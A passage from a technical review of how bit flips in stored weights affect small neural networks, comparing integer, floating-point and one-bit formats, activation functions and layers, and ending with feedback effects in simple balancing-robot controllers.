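If y is the correct sum of a neuron's weighted inputs and y′ the damaged one, the expected squared error is

E[(y′ − y)²] = p(1−p) · (4^B − 1)/3 · Σxᵢ² + p² · (Σxᵢ(1 + 2wᵢ))²

The second term arises because the errors do not average to zero. For a large positive weight, the possible decreases are larger in total than the possible increases, so flips lower it on average. At realistic flip rates this term is tiny because it contains p². For ten inputs of 1, ten weights of 40 and p = 10⁻⁵, the first term is about 2.2 and the second about 0.00007.

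The formula applies only to independent flips, so it does not cover bursts that hit neighbouring bits. Bacellar and colleagues describe it as a first approximation for isolated upsets and warn that correlated faults could do more damage.

Ma and Bloom measured how much damage flipping each bit does in six small networks of 18,000 to 70,000 parameters, mainly to test a method of repairing damaged weights. The networks predict quantities such as house prices or the remaining life of a jet engine. They measured damage as the relative rise in the root-mean-square error of the network's output. The table compares their results with the formula and with a simpler rule in which damage is proportional to the size of the error in the weight.

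| Flipped bit | Share of squared weight error | Share of unsquared weight error | Share of output damage, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 6.25% | 24.7% | 12.8% |
| 6 | 18.75% | 25.1% | 31.6% |
| 7 (sign) | 75% | 50.2% | 55.5% |

The order is the same in every column, but the sign bit is less dominant in practice than the formula suggests, partly because squaring exaggerates large errors. Even without squaring, a sign flip moves a weight twice as far as a flip of bit 6 but did only 1.76 times as much damage. The networks' activation function, a leaky rectifier, may explain this. It shrinks negative sums to a hundredth of their size, so once an error has pushed a sum below zero, pushing it further makes little difference. The PrioriFI experiments showed that the order can even reverse in individual weights.

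Ma and Bloom give the shares just after a sentence about three-bit bursts but later call them single-bit damage, so their match with the single-flip formula is not quite certain.

### Floating point

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a fraction that fills in the detail:

value = (−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

This is the 32-bit version, FP32. The number 0.5 is 1 × 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126:

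| | Sign (bit 31) | Exponent (bits 30 to 23) | Fraction (bits 22 to 0) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 01111110 | all zeros | 0.5 |
| Top exponent bit flipped | 0 | 11111110 | all zeros | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

In 32-bit floating point, a weight of 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126. Flipping the exponent's top bit raises it to 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷. Flipping the sign bit instead gives −0.5, flipping the top bit of the fraction gives 0.75, and flipping the lowest bit of the fraction gives about 0.50000006.

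Flipping a bit in an integer weight adds or subtracts a fixed amount, which doubles with each higher bit. Flipping exponent bit j in a floating-point weight multiplies or divides the weight by 2^(2^j), because it adds or subtracts 2^j in the exponent. *RangeGuard* (2026) gives the same formula. From the lowest exponent bit to the highest, the factors are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, 4.3 billion, 1.8 × 10¹⁹ and 3.4 × 10³⁸, each the square of the one before.

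Only a flip from zero to one makes the weight larger. A flip from one to zero shrinks it, at worst to almost zero, which is like removing one connection from the network. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) reports that only flips from zero to one did severe damage in five image classifiers. Most trained weights lie between −1 and 1, and those weights all have a zero in their top exponent bit. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes the same pattern in the six biases of a network's last layer, all smaller than 1 in magnitude.

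The other exponent bits of such a weight are much safer. If the weight's magnitude is between about 0.00003 and 1, its stored exponent always begins with 0111. Flipping one of those three ones divides the weight by at least 65,536, and flipping any of the last four exponent bits leaves its magnitude below 2. A typical FP32 weight therefore has only one dangerous bit out of 32, the highest exponent bit.

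If a weight is at least 1 but less than 2, flipping the top exponent bit produces an exponent of all ones, which the format reserves for infinity and invalid results. From 2 upwards, the top exponent bit is already one, so the dangerous flips are those that turn a lower exponent bit from zero to one. Lange and colleagues give an example in which flipping one of these lower bits multiplies a weight by 4.3 billion, turning 12.38 into about 53 billion.

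In 2019, Yan and colleagues ranked the three parts of an FP32 number by searching for the most harmful single flip in each of three image classifiers. The worst exponent flip lowered accuracy by 70 to 80 percentage points in every layer they listed, which reduced the networks to guessing. The worst sign flip lowered it by 28 points, and the worst fraction flip by less than one. Random flips are much milder than these worst cases. When Lange and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in three networks that find clouds in satellite images, most flips had a negligible effect, although exponent flips again did the most harm.

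Shorter floating-point formats have fewer exponent bits, fewer fraction bits or both. BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 bits cut off, so it keeps the full exponent. FP16 has fewer exponent bits, so the largest change one flip can cause is smaller. FP8 has two versions, E5M2 and E4M3, named for their numbers of exponent and fraction bits.

| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | 0.5 after its top exponent bit flips |
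|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 32,768 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 32,768 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 128 |

A random flip is twice as likely to hit the dangerous bit in BF16 as in FP32, because BF16 drops 16 of FP32's harmless bits. At the same bit error rate, each weight's one dangerous bit flips with the same probability p in both formats.

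*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports the same order for large language models, with quantised integers recovering best from flips, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. In one FP16 model, flipping the top exponent bit cut accuracy on a question-answering test to 63%, while flipping other bits left it between 80% and 93%. These tests flipped bits in the calculations, not in the stored weights. A flip in a stored weight persists, so it could do more harm than these figures suggest.

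Bacellar and colleagues also derive an expected squared error for floating-point weights. The formula is less simple than the integer one because it depends on which exponent bits of each weight are zero. For a weight of 0.5 in FP32, the top exponent bit alone contributes about p × (1.7 × 10³⁸)², or roughly 3 × 10⁷¹ at p = 10⁻⁵. Almost all of this average comes from an event with a one in 100,000 chance, so it is a poor description of a typical damaged network. Counting how often a dangerous bit flips is more useful, and it predicts quite well where floating-point networks fail.

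### Integers with a shared scale and zero point

When a quantised network runs, it converts each stored integer to a real weight:

real weight = S(w − Z)

Here w is the stored integer, S is the scale and Z is the zero point, the integer that stands for a real weight of zero. Engineers call this scheme affine quantisation. All the weights in a layer usually share one S and one Z. In *Dependability analysis of neural networks implemented in Arduino*, Gracia-Morán, Ruiz and colleagues (2025) set the scale by dividing the range of the weights by 255, the number of steps between the lowest and highest eight-bit integers.

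Suppose the weights in a layer run from −1.00 to 1.55. The scale is then 0.01 and the zero point is −28, so a stored 40 stands for 0.01 × (40 + 28) = 0.68. Three different flips show the problem:

- Flipping the sign bit of the stored weight turns 40 into −88, and the real weight falls from 0.68 to −0.60. Every other weight stays correct.
- Flipping the sign bit of the zero point turns −28 into 100. Every weight in the layer falls by 1.28.
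- Flipping the top exponent bit of the scale, if the scale is an FP32 number, turns 0.01 into 3.4 × 10³⁶. Every weight in the layer grows by the same factor.

If the scale and zero point stay intact, Bacellar and colleagues' integer result still holds, multiplied by S². Ma and Bloom's experiments fall under this case, because they never struck the scales. If the zero point can also flip, the variance of the sum before scaling is

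Σxᵢ² · Var(w′ᵢ) + (Σxᵢ)² · Var(Z′)

For ten inputs of 1, the first factor is 10 and the second is 100. Errors in separate weights partly cancel, but an error in the zero point shifts every product in the same direction.

Bacellar and colleagues call such faults rare because the shared numbers take up so few bits. An eight-bit zero point and a 32-bit scale make up 40 of the 32,808 bits, or 0.12%, in a layer that connects 64 neurons to 64 others, and about 1% in a layer with eight inputs and 64 neurons. But in the smallest controllers, a flip often lands in the shared numbers. They take up 40 of the 88 bits, or 45%, in the first layer of the three-neuron balancing robot, which has six weights.

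Most flips in those 40 bits are not catastrophic, though. A quantised controller with three layers has three scales and therefore three top exponent bits that could ruin a layer, whereas a floating-point controller with 5,000 weights and biases has about 5,000 dangerous bits. Designers sometimes give each neuron its own scale, as Ma and Bloom did, because finer scaling usually improves accuracy. A flip in a scale then damages one neuron instead of a whole layer, but a controller with two layers of 64 neurons and four outputs has 132 scales that could be hit instead of three.

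In *From Characterization to Microarchitecture*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related case by injecting flips into the design of an AI chip that uses block floating point, a format in which a block of numbers shares one exponent. In the chip's memories, flips in the individual fractions rarely made a network fail, and exponent flips caused most of the loss. In its arithmetic circuits, an exponent flip caused much larger errors than in ordinary floating point because it rescaled the whole block. Their networks were image classifiers and language models much larger than a controller, but the way an error in a shared exponent spreads through its block does not depend on network size.

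The effect of a wrong scale also depends on what the network is used for. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, and multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest. *ZOBNN* (Ghavami, Shahidzadeh and colleagues, 2024) omits the scaling step after the last layer for this reason. A classifier could therefore still pick the same class after a flip in its last scale, as long as the numbers do not overflow. In a controller that drives a motor, the same flip would push every nonzero command to its limit, a fault that tests on classifiers can easily miss.

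### One-bit weights

A binary neural network stores each weight as a single bit b and uses it as 2b − 1, so a zero means −1 and a one means +1. Every flip reverses a weight, and the change is always 2. No bit can produce a huge number, but there are no harmless low-order bits either. Bacellar and colleagues' result for a neuron with one-bit weights is

E[(y′ − y)²] = 4p(1−p) · Σxᵢ² + 4p² · (Σxᵢwᵢ)²

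Most of the apparent advantage of this factor of 4 over the integer formula's 21,845 comes from a difference in units. The integer formula counts the error in integer steps, and the scale makes those steps small. Measuring the error relative to a typical weight gives a fair comparison.

If eight-bit weights range from −4 to 4 times the typical weight size, one step is 8/255 of that size and the variance is 21,845 × (8/255)² × p, or about 21.5p. For one-bit weights it is 4p. At the same bit error rate, one-bit weights therefore still have lower variance, but by a factor of about five, not 5,000. Their variance is lower because they have an eighth as many bits to flip. Each flip does slightly more harm to a one-bit weight, with an average squared error of 4, compared with 2.7 for an eight-bit weight.

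Cutting the number of bits in an integer weight makes it safer only if the range also shrinks relative to the typical weight. The factor (4^B − 1)/3 in the integer formula falls quickly as the number of bits B falls, and Bacellar and colleagues conclude that lower precision improves resilience. If the range of real weights stays the same, however, the scale grows as B falls and cancels the benefit. With the range above, the variance is 21.5p for eight bits, 24p for four and 36p for two. Switching from floating point to integers matters much more because it removes the exponent from every weight.

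### How the formats compare in experiments

Bacellar and colleagues tested their theory on small networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits, items of clothing and spoken keywords, and detecting faulty toy machines by their sound. The researchers group these tasks under MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark for small devices. They ran about 100 trials at each bit error rate.

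Averaged over the tasks, FP32 and FP16 networks did no better than guessing once p reached about 10⁻⁵. One-bit networks stayed usable up to about 10⁻³, where FP32 and FP16 had lost about 62% of accuracy on average. The integer networks also tolerated much higher flip rates than the floating-point ones. They used a shared scale and zero point for each layer, because plain integers were not accurate enough even without faults. The experiments therefore support quantised integers as used in practice, but they do not test the plain integer formula on its own.

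The number of dangerous bits explains the floating-point collapse. The digit network has about 203,500 weights and biases, and nearly every one has a single dangerous bit. At p = 10⁻⁵, about two of those bits flip on average, and the chance that at least one flips is 87%. At p = 10⁻⁶, that chance is 18%. FP16 collapsed at about the same rate as FP32, so multiplying a weight by 65,536, as a dangerous flip does in FP16, is evidently enough to ruin a network too.

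The collapse point therefore depends on the number of weights as well as the number format. A floating-point controller with 5,000 weights would average two dangerous flips only when p reached 4 × 10⁻⁴. At the reference rate of 10⁻⁶ upsets per bit per day, one of its dangerous bits would flip about every 200 days.

One-bit weights still do better when the networks are compared by number of flips. The FP32 digit network holds 6.5 million bits and fails at p = 10⁻⁵, or about 65 flips. Its one-bit version holds about 204,000 bits and still works at p = 10⁻³, or about 200 flips. Each flip in the one-bit version changes its weight more than a typical FP32 flip would, but no single flip can make the network fail.

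A network called binary may still contain floating-point numbers, which designers often keep in the first and last layers and in the normalisation steps between layers to recover lost accuracy. Ghavami and colleagues tested such a network and found almost no loss at p = 10⁻⁵, but at 10⁻⁴ its accuracy was 50% below normal. Bacellar and colleagues' one-bit networks tolerated ten times that rate. When Ghavami and colleagues injected faults one layer at a time, faults in the one-bit layers reduced accuracy the least, even though those layers took up most of the memory. A few floating-point exponents had limited the fault tolerance of the whole network, and quantising the remaining floating-point numbers raised accuracy at 10⁻⁴ by up to 32% in one network and 25% in another.

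Integers also did better than floating point in a neutron-beam experiment on FPGAs that Ghavami and colleagues cite. An eight-bit integer design completed more than six times as many fault-free runs as an FP32 design. The experiment compared whole circuits, so part of the gain may come from the integer design having less hardware in the beam.

Results from a very small controller are less one-sided. Gracia-Morán and colleagues built a mobile robot around an Arduino Uno, a hobbyist circuit board with two kilobytes of working memory. Its network has three distance sensors as inputs, five middle neurons, and three outputs for speed and direction. They flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, in three formats, and measured the share of outputs that changed and the share of those changes that exceeded 5%. The product of these two shares is the share of all outputs that a single flip changes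 by more than 5%. Multiplying it by the number of bits in a weight allows the formats to be compared at equal bit error rate.

| Format | Outputs changed by a single flip | Outputs wrong by more than 5% | Relative failures at equal bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 6.2% | 0.57% | 18 |
| BF16 | 10.2% | 1.2% | 19 |
| INT8 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 15 |

A bit flip in the INT8 network was the least likely to change an output but the most likely to cause a large error, more than three times as likely as in FP32. Most FP32 flips land in fraction bits, where they barely change the weight's value. At the same bit error rate, the INT8 network still had about a fifth fewer large errors than the FP32 network, because it has a quarter as many bits and so fewer flips.

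This is much smaller than the hundredfold gap between floating-point and one-bit weights in Bacellar and colleagues' tests. The robot's neurons use the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps every output between −1 and 1. Even a weight of 10³⁸ can only push an output to its limit, and it changes nothing if the output is already there. Bit flips in floating-point weights do the most damage in networks whose neurons can output arbitrarily large values, such as those that use the rectifier. The robot results come from one trained network with about 30 weights, so the exact ratios would probably differ in another.

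### What the safer formats cost without faults

Bacellar and colleagues describe the accuracy lost by using one-bit weights but give no figures. On spoken keywords, the FP32 network started out slightly more accurate than the one-bit network but collapsed much earlier. Ghavami and colleagues report that making a network fully binary significantly reduces its accuracy, which is why designers put some floating-point numbers back. Eight-bit integers usually reduce accuracy much less, and many devices already use them to save memory and time.

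Controllers may lose little performance when their weights are stored in few bits. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025) cites earlier work in which such weights often did not lower a controller's score. It also replaces weights with small tables of stored bits, and these controllers matched full-precision networks on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) gives a procedure for finding the smallest format for a given task. The designer first looks for the fewest bits per weight and per internal signal that still match the FP32 score, then reduces the number of neurons, and finally reduces the precision of the inputs. The designer then tests the finished controller against noise in its sensor readings, but not against flipped bits in its weights.

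## How a wrong weight changes the network's output, or fails to

Many flips in stored weights never change what a network does. This depends partly on the value of the flipped bit and partly on the calculations between the weight and the output, some of which shrink or remove the error.

### Inputs that hide the error

A neuron multiplies each weight by an input x, so an error Δw in the weight changes the neuron's sum by Δw × x. If a bit flip raises the balancing robot's tilt weight from 1.5 to 3.5, the sum is wrong by 0.4 at a tilt of 0.2 but correct at a tilt of zero. The fault therefore has no effect while the robot stands upright and gets worse as it leans. A test that keeps the robot close to upright would underestimate the fault's effect.

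Inputs of exactly zero are common inside a network that uses the rectifier (ReLU), because every neuron with a negative sum outputs zero. An error in a weight that multiplies such an output disappears. Bacellar and colleagues account for this by counting only the k inputs to a neuron that are not zero. The expected squared error in the sum is then roughly proportional to

k · Var(Δw) + k² · E[Δw]²

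where Var(Δw) is the variance of the error in a weight and E[Δw] is its mean. As in the integer formula, the second term is negligible at realistic flip rates, so if only 16 of a neuron's 64 inputs are active, its expected squared error is about a quarter of what it would be with all 64 active.

Zero inputs do not hide every fault. A bias is not multiplied by an input, so its error always enters the sum in full. A zero input also cannot hide a floating-point weight that has become infinite or NaN ("not a number"), because multiplying either by zero gives NaN.

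### What the activation function does to the error

The neuron next passes its sum through an activation function. Call the correct sum y and the error in it ξ. If y is positive, a ReLU neuron passes on the whole of ξ unless ξ is negative enough to push the sum below zero. In that case the output drops to zero and is wrong by y, however large ξ was. Bacellar and colleagues combine the two cases into an expected squared error for the output a:

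E[(Δa)²] = ∫ ξ² f(ξ) dξ (from −y to ∞) + y² · P(ξ ≤ −y)

Here f(ξ) is the probability density of the error. The first term has no upper limit, so even a huge positive error passes through unchanged. The paper calls the case of a negative y symmetric, but it is milder. A ReLU neuron that should output zero still does so after any negative error, and after any positive error too small to lift the sum above zero.

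The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x/τ)), keeps the output between 0 and 1. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) keeps it between −1 and 1. The number τ, called the temperature, sets how gradually the sigmoid rises. As τ shrinks towards zero, the curve becomes a step that jumps from 0 to 1 when the sum crosses zero, and the expected squared error becomes

P(sign(y + ξ) ≠ sign(y))

which is the probability that the fault changes the sign of the sum.

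The table shows what happens to a neuron whose correct sum is 0.25.

| Activation | Correct output | Change if ξ = +10 | Change if ξ = −10 | Change if ξ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.25 | +10 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sigmoid (τ = 1) | 0.56 | +0.44 | −0.56 | −0.07 |
| Tanh | 0.24 | +0.76 | −1.24 | −0.29 |
| Step | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The large positive error changes ReLU's output far more than the others', but the large negative error changes it the least. The error of +10 does not change the step function's output, but the error of −0.3 reverses it completely because the correct sum was so close to zero. If the correct sum had been 5, the error of −0.3 would not have changed the output either.

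Bacellar and colleagues rank the step function as the most resilient to large errors, followed by tanh and the ordinary sigmoid, then a high-temperature sigmoid, and finally ReLU. They describe the high-temperature sigmoid as unbounded because it is nearly a straight line, and they estimate its squared error as about E[ξ²]/(16τ²). The straight-line approximation holds only while the sum is small compared with τ. The sigmoid's output always stays between 0 and 1, so its squared error can never exceed 1.

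They then varied the activation in the FP32 version of their one-hidden-layer networks, and the results broadly followed the ranking. Networks with ReLU failed at the lowest bit error rates, and those with step functions or low-temperature sigmoids tolerated the highest. The set-up favoured bounded functions, though, because bit flips in floating-point weights can produce enormous errors, which bounding limits best, and because nearly 99% of the weights in the digit-recognition network come before the hidden neurons' activation. In the robot's three-neuron network, three of the nine weights come after that activation, so bounding the hidden neurons does not limit errors in those three.

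A test on a small image classifier gave a similar order. Dennis and Pope, in *A Framework for Developing Robust Machine Learning Models in Harsh Environments*, used a 7,634-parameter network that classifies satellite images by whether they contain a ship. They flipped seven chosen bits in every parameter, one at a time, and also simulated multi-bit upsets. In the basic version of the network, average accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points with ReLU and by about 1.8 with sigmoid, tanh or a sine function.

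Two functions that Dennis and Pope designed for this purpose did better still. The function x·e^(−x²) lost 1.3 points, and a version with negative outputs set to zero lost 1.2. Both fall back to zero for large inputs, so a neuron with a huge error in its input contributes almost nothing to the calculation, whereas a sigmoid or tanh neuron would stay at its limit. The losses overstate the effect of a random flip, because three of the seven chosen bits were exponent bits, compared with eight of the 32 bits in a real weight.

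### Why the layer matters

An error that changes a neuron's output can still fade or grow in later layers. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* traces this in a U-Net, a network that assigns each pixel of a road scene to one of six classes. The first half, the encoder, condenses the image step by step, and the second half, the decoder, expands it again. Skip connections carry the outputs of early layers directly to late ones. The network has 31 million parameters, far more than a small controller, but the results show where errors fade because the researchers injected 155,000 flips group by group. They measured damage as the share of pixels whose class changed.

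A parameter's sign strongly affects how much damage a bit flip does. An exponent flip can make a small bias enormous, but it doesn't change the bias's sign. If the bias is negative, the next ReLU usually outputs zero, which blocks most of the error, whereas a positive bias lets the error through. Bias flips generally do more damage in layers where a larger share of the biases are positive. That share is 94% in one late decoder layer and 9% in one encoder layer.

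Bit flips at the bottom of the U, between encoder and decoder, rarely changed the output because the weights there are so small that the layers contribute almost nothing to it. Even so, training shallower networks with fewer filters gave considerably worse results.

The most sensitive layers were the first encoder layers, whose errors reach the output through the skip connections, and the last decoder layers. Dennis and Pope also found the first and last layers most sensitive in their much smaller network. Errors in biases did more damage there than errors in weights, possibly in part because the simulated bursts often hit a larger share of a layer's few biases than of its many weights. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) also reports that the first layer of a one-bit classifier was the most vulnerable, although those faults hit temporary storage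 in the circuit rather than the stored weights.

In the U-Net, the most dangerous parameters belonged to batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's sums:

output = γ · (sum − μ) / √v + β

The mean μ and variance v come from the training data, while γ and β are learned. Many of the 32-bit γ values lie between 1 and 2, so flipping the top exponent bit of one of these gives NaN, which spreads through every later calculation and ruins the whole image. This happened even in the layers at the bottom of the U, where other errors vanished.

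Designers can remove this weak point by merging γ into the preceding weights after training, which is called folding. Folding eliminated the parameters with the highest error rates, but it also made the biases larger. In the first layer, all 32 biases lay between −1 and 1 before folding, and only 15 did afterwards. A flip is more likely to turn a larger bias into NaN or a huge number, and bias flips did more damage after folding.

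Biases were also the weak point of the quantised U-Net, which stored its weights in eight bits but its biases in 32. Flips in the weights had almost no effect outside the first layer. Where biases mattered most, they rarely exceeded about 131,000 (2¹⁷), so a flip in bit 30 changed a bias by roughly 8,000 times that value. In a controller with 4,864 eight-bit weights and 132 biases of 32 bits, the biases would take up about 10% of the parameter memory. Storing them in fewer bits, where accuracy allows, would limit the damage.

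### The last layer and the pruned network

The six biases of the last layer are a case where simple reasoning predicts the damage. If a flip makes a negative bias enormous, the network never chooses that class again, and the wrong pixels are those that belonged to it. If a flip makes a positive bias enormous, the network chooses that class everywhere, and all the other pixels are wrong. For the six biases, the expected damage is

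(0 + 55.09 + 4.41 + 73.05 + 7.47 + 83.73) / 6 = 37.3%

The measured figure was 34%. The researchers attributed the difference to chance, because their random flips did not hit the six biases equally often.

They also pruned the network by removing whole filters that had little influence on the result, which cut the parameters from 31.14 million to 0.31 million with almost no loss of accuracy. The last layer's six biases stayed nearly unchanged, and there the prediction was 37.2% and the measurement 32%. Elsewhere a flip did more damage on average than before, because pruning had removed many parameters where a flip would have been harmless.

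The pruned network also has far fewer flips. Assuming 20 FIT per megabit of memory, the paper gives rates of 5 upsets an hour for the full quantised network and 0.05 for the pruned one. Both rates are a million times too high. One FIT is one failure per billion hours, so the full network, at about 240 megabits, would have roughly 5 upsets per million hours, or one every 23 years. The ratio of 100 to 1 between the two networks is correct.

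### Choosing a class or giving a command

A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so an error changes its choice only if a different class then scores highest. A controller outputs the motor command itself, so an error in the output is an error in the command. The table shows the same error added to the second of three class scores and to a motor command, which the motor limits to between −1 and 1.

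| Error | Scores for A, B and C | Class chosen | Motor command |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1, 0.7, −0.4 | A | 0.30 |
| +0.1 | 2.1, 0.8, −0.4 | A | 0.40 |
| +1.3 | 2.1, 2.0, −0.4 | A | 1.00 (limit) |
| +1.5 | 2.1, 2.2, −0.4 | B | 1.00 (limit) |

An error of 0.1 makes the command a third too strong but doesn't change the classifier's answer. An error of 1.3 is enough to drive the motor to full power, and the classifier is still right. The classifier's margin depends on the input, so a fault that doesn't change its answer on a clear image may cause a mistake on an ambiguous one. A controller that chooses from a few fixed actions, such as left, right or stop, behaves like a classifier in this respect.

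In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) flipped bits in the intermediate results of six classifiers and two networks that steer a car from camera images. Because the faults were in the calculations rather than in stored weights, they lasted for only one image. One flip changed the steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°.

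About 15% of flips changed the classifiers' answers. For the steering networks, Chen and colleagues counted errors above 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees, and the failure rates averaged across these thresholds were 25% and 20%. These rates are only loosely comparable with the classifiers' rate because lower thresholds would have made them higher.

The difference became clearer when Chen and colleagues limited the values inside the networks to their normal range. Failures fell to 0.44% in the classifiers and 0.49% in one steering network, but only to 7.35% in the other, which calculates its angle with an arctangent. The arctangent keeps the angle between -90° and 90°, but that range still allows serious errors. An input of 0.5 instead of 0 makes the steering angle wrong by 27°.

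With two to five flips at once, the failure rate of the range-limited classifiers stayed about the same, but the steering networks failed more often with each additional flip. Limiting the range makes large errors smaller, and a smaller error often leaves a classifier's chosen class unchanged but still alters a steering command. Tests on classifiers therefore probably overstate how well bounded activations would work in a motor controller.

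### Are bounded activations always better?

Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe later retrained their U-Net with other activations. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) compares ReLU with the sigmoid and the hard sigmoid, which approximates the sigmoid with straight lines and takes less computation. In the full-size network, a flip changed on average 4.21% of pixels with ReLU, 2.55% with the sigmoid and 2.30% with the hard sigmoid.

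Flips of the top exponent bit show where the gain came from. With ReLU, these flips changed 35% of pixels on average, although only 8% of the parameters were in the range where such a flip gives NaN or infinity. With the sigmoid, they changed 18% of pixels, and 14% of the parameters were in that range. Bounding therefore removed most of the damage from values that were very large but finite, but it did not stop NaN, because the sigmoid of NaN is also NaN.

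A bounded activation also does not protect the last layer, because that layer comes after it. Flips of the top exponent bit in the last layer's biases changed 70% of pixels in the sigmoid network, twice as many as in the ReLU network. Five of the sigmoid network's six last-layer biases happened to be positive, so most of these flips made the network assign one class to the entire image.

When there were no faults, networks with bounded activations were less accurate than the ReLU network and slower to train and run. ReLU scored 88.5, the sigmoid 84.8 and the hard sigmoid 82.7 on a standard measure of how well the predicted regions match the true ones, weighted to give rare classes more influence. The bounded networks needed 1,000 training passes through the data instead of 200. On an embedded board, the ReLU network processed 22.7 images a second, the hard-sigmoid network 19.8 and the sigmoid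 network 0.6, because the board's accelerator could not calculate the sigmoid. Step functions are even harder to train, because ordinary training relies on slopes and a step function's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump.

The ReLU network also tolerated much heavier pruning, and this can reverse the ranking at equal bit error rate, where a smaller network collects fewer flips. Multiplying the average damage per flip by the number of parameters gives a rough comparison:

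| Activation | Pixels changed per flip, after pruning | Parameters left (millions) | Relative damage at equal bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.16% | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| Sigmoid | 2.87% | 1.38 | 4.0 |
| Hard sigmoid | 3.36% | 1.47 | 4.9 |

The pruned ReLU network comes out best, even though each flip does about twice as much damage. The calculation is approximate because Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues injected similar numbers of flips into large and small layers, so their averages do not describe a flip at a random place in memory. In the quantised versions, damage per flip fell to 0.76%, 0.14% and 0.24%. The same multiplication then gives 0.24, 0.19 and 0.35, which puts the sigmoid network slightly ahead.

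Boundedness may not be the only property that helps. *On the Relationship Between Robustness and Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) studied attacks that flip chosen bits in networks that process connected data. It reports that networks with ReLU were particularly vulnerable and that the sigmoid and SiLU improved resilience. SiLU has no upper limit and passes large positive values on almost unchanged, much as ReLU does.

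Bounded activations probably help a controller with eight-bit weights less than they helped the networks in the floating-point experiments. If a flip raises a neuron's sum from 0.25 to 0.45, ReLU passes on an error of 0.20 and tanh passes on 0.18. ReLU also outputs many exact zeros, and a wrong weight in the next layer has no effect when its input is zero, whereas a sigmoid neuron outputs 0.5 when its sum is zero. The quantised U-Net still did better with bounded activations, but its harmful flips were mostly in the 32-bit biases, where a flip can cause a far larger error than in an eight-bit weight.

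## What bit flips do to small networks that control machines

When a flipped bit in a weight makes the controller send a wrong command, the machine moves, the next sensor reading reflects that movement, and the controller processes the new reading with the same wrong weight. This loop from output back to input, called feedback, can shrink the error until it vanishes or enlarge it until the machine crashes. The outcome depends on the machine as well as the network, so comparing the damaged network's outputs with the correct ones is not enough to predict it.

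Controller tests therefore usually run the damaged network with a simulated machine and measure how well the machine performs. The measure may be how long a controller keeps a pole balanced or how far a drone flies before a collision. *BERRY* (2023), which trains drones to cope with memory errors caused by low voltage, also counts completed missions.

### A controller with one weight

The simplest case is a balancing robot whose controller has a single weight. Let x be the robot's tilt in degrees. Without a command, the tilt grows by 5% at every step. The controller multiplies the tilt by its weight k and reduces the tilt by that amount, so

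x(t+1) = (1.05 − k) · x(t)

With k = 0.25, each step shrinks the tilt to 80% of its previous value. The robot stays upright as long as k is between 0.05 and 2.05, which keeps the factor 1.05 − k between −1 and 1. The computer stores k as the eight-bit integer 32, with a scale of 1/128. The table shows what each bit flip does to a robot that starts with a tilt of 1 degree.

| Flipped bit | Stored integer | k | Factor per step | Tilt after ten steps |
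|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.11° |
| 0 | 33 | 0.258 | 0.79 | 0.10° |
| 1 | 34 | 0.266 | 0.78 | 0.09° |
| 2 | 36 | 0.281 | 0.77 | 0.07° |
| 3 | 40 | 0.313 | 0.74 | 0.05° |
| 4 | 48 | 0.375 | 0.68 | 0.02° |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.6° and growing |
| 6 | 96 | 0.75 | 0.30 | almost zero |
| 7 (sign) | −96 | −0.75 | 1.80 | fallen over |

Six of the eight flips leave the robot stable. Flipping bit 7 reverses the command, so the motor pushes the robot in the direction it is already falling. Flipping bit 5 removes the correction, and the robot falls slowly. Flipping bit 6 changes the weight by twice as much as flipping bit 5, so at a tilt of 1 degree the command is wrong by 0.5 degrees rather than 0.25. Yet with bit 6 flipped, the robot recovers faster than it did with the correct weight. A test that measured only the output error would wrongly rank the flip in bit 6 as more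 harmful than the flip in bit 5.

The effects of these flips depend on the machine. If the tilt shrank by 5% per step without any command, flipping bit 5 would be harmless, because the tilt would still be multiplied by 0.95 at each step. If the tilt readings reached the controller two steps late, the unstable robot would stay up only for k between 0.05 and about 0.60. Flipping bit 6 would then make it swing back and forth, further each time, until it fell.

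The number of fatal bits also depends on the stored value. A controller that stores 48 instead of 32 still keeps the robot upright, and only a flip of the sign bit is fatal. Flipping bit 5 turns 48 into 16, which gives k = 0.125, still enough to prevent a fall. Storing 48 therefore halves the number of fatal bits without changing the network's size or number format.

An error in a bias is less dangerous here. If a flip adds 0.1 degrees of tilt at every step, the robot settles at a lean of 0.1 / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5 degrees, where the correction balances the error, and does not fall.

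*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied much larger networks, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and also found that output errors measured on fixed inputs did not predict whether the robot would fail its task. Three deliberately chosen flips reduced success on one set of simulated tasks from 88% to zero, whereas 300 random flips did no harm. Radiation-induced flips resemble the random ones, but a small controller has far fewer weights, so 300 flips would probably be more likely to harm it.

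### How long a machine can wait for a repair

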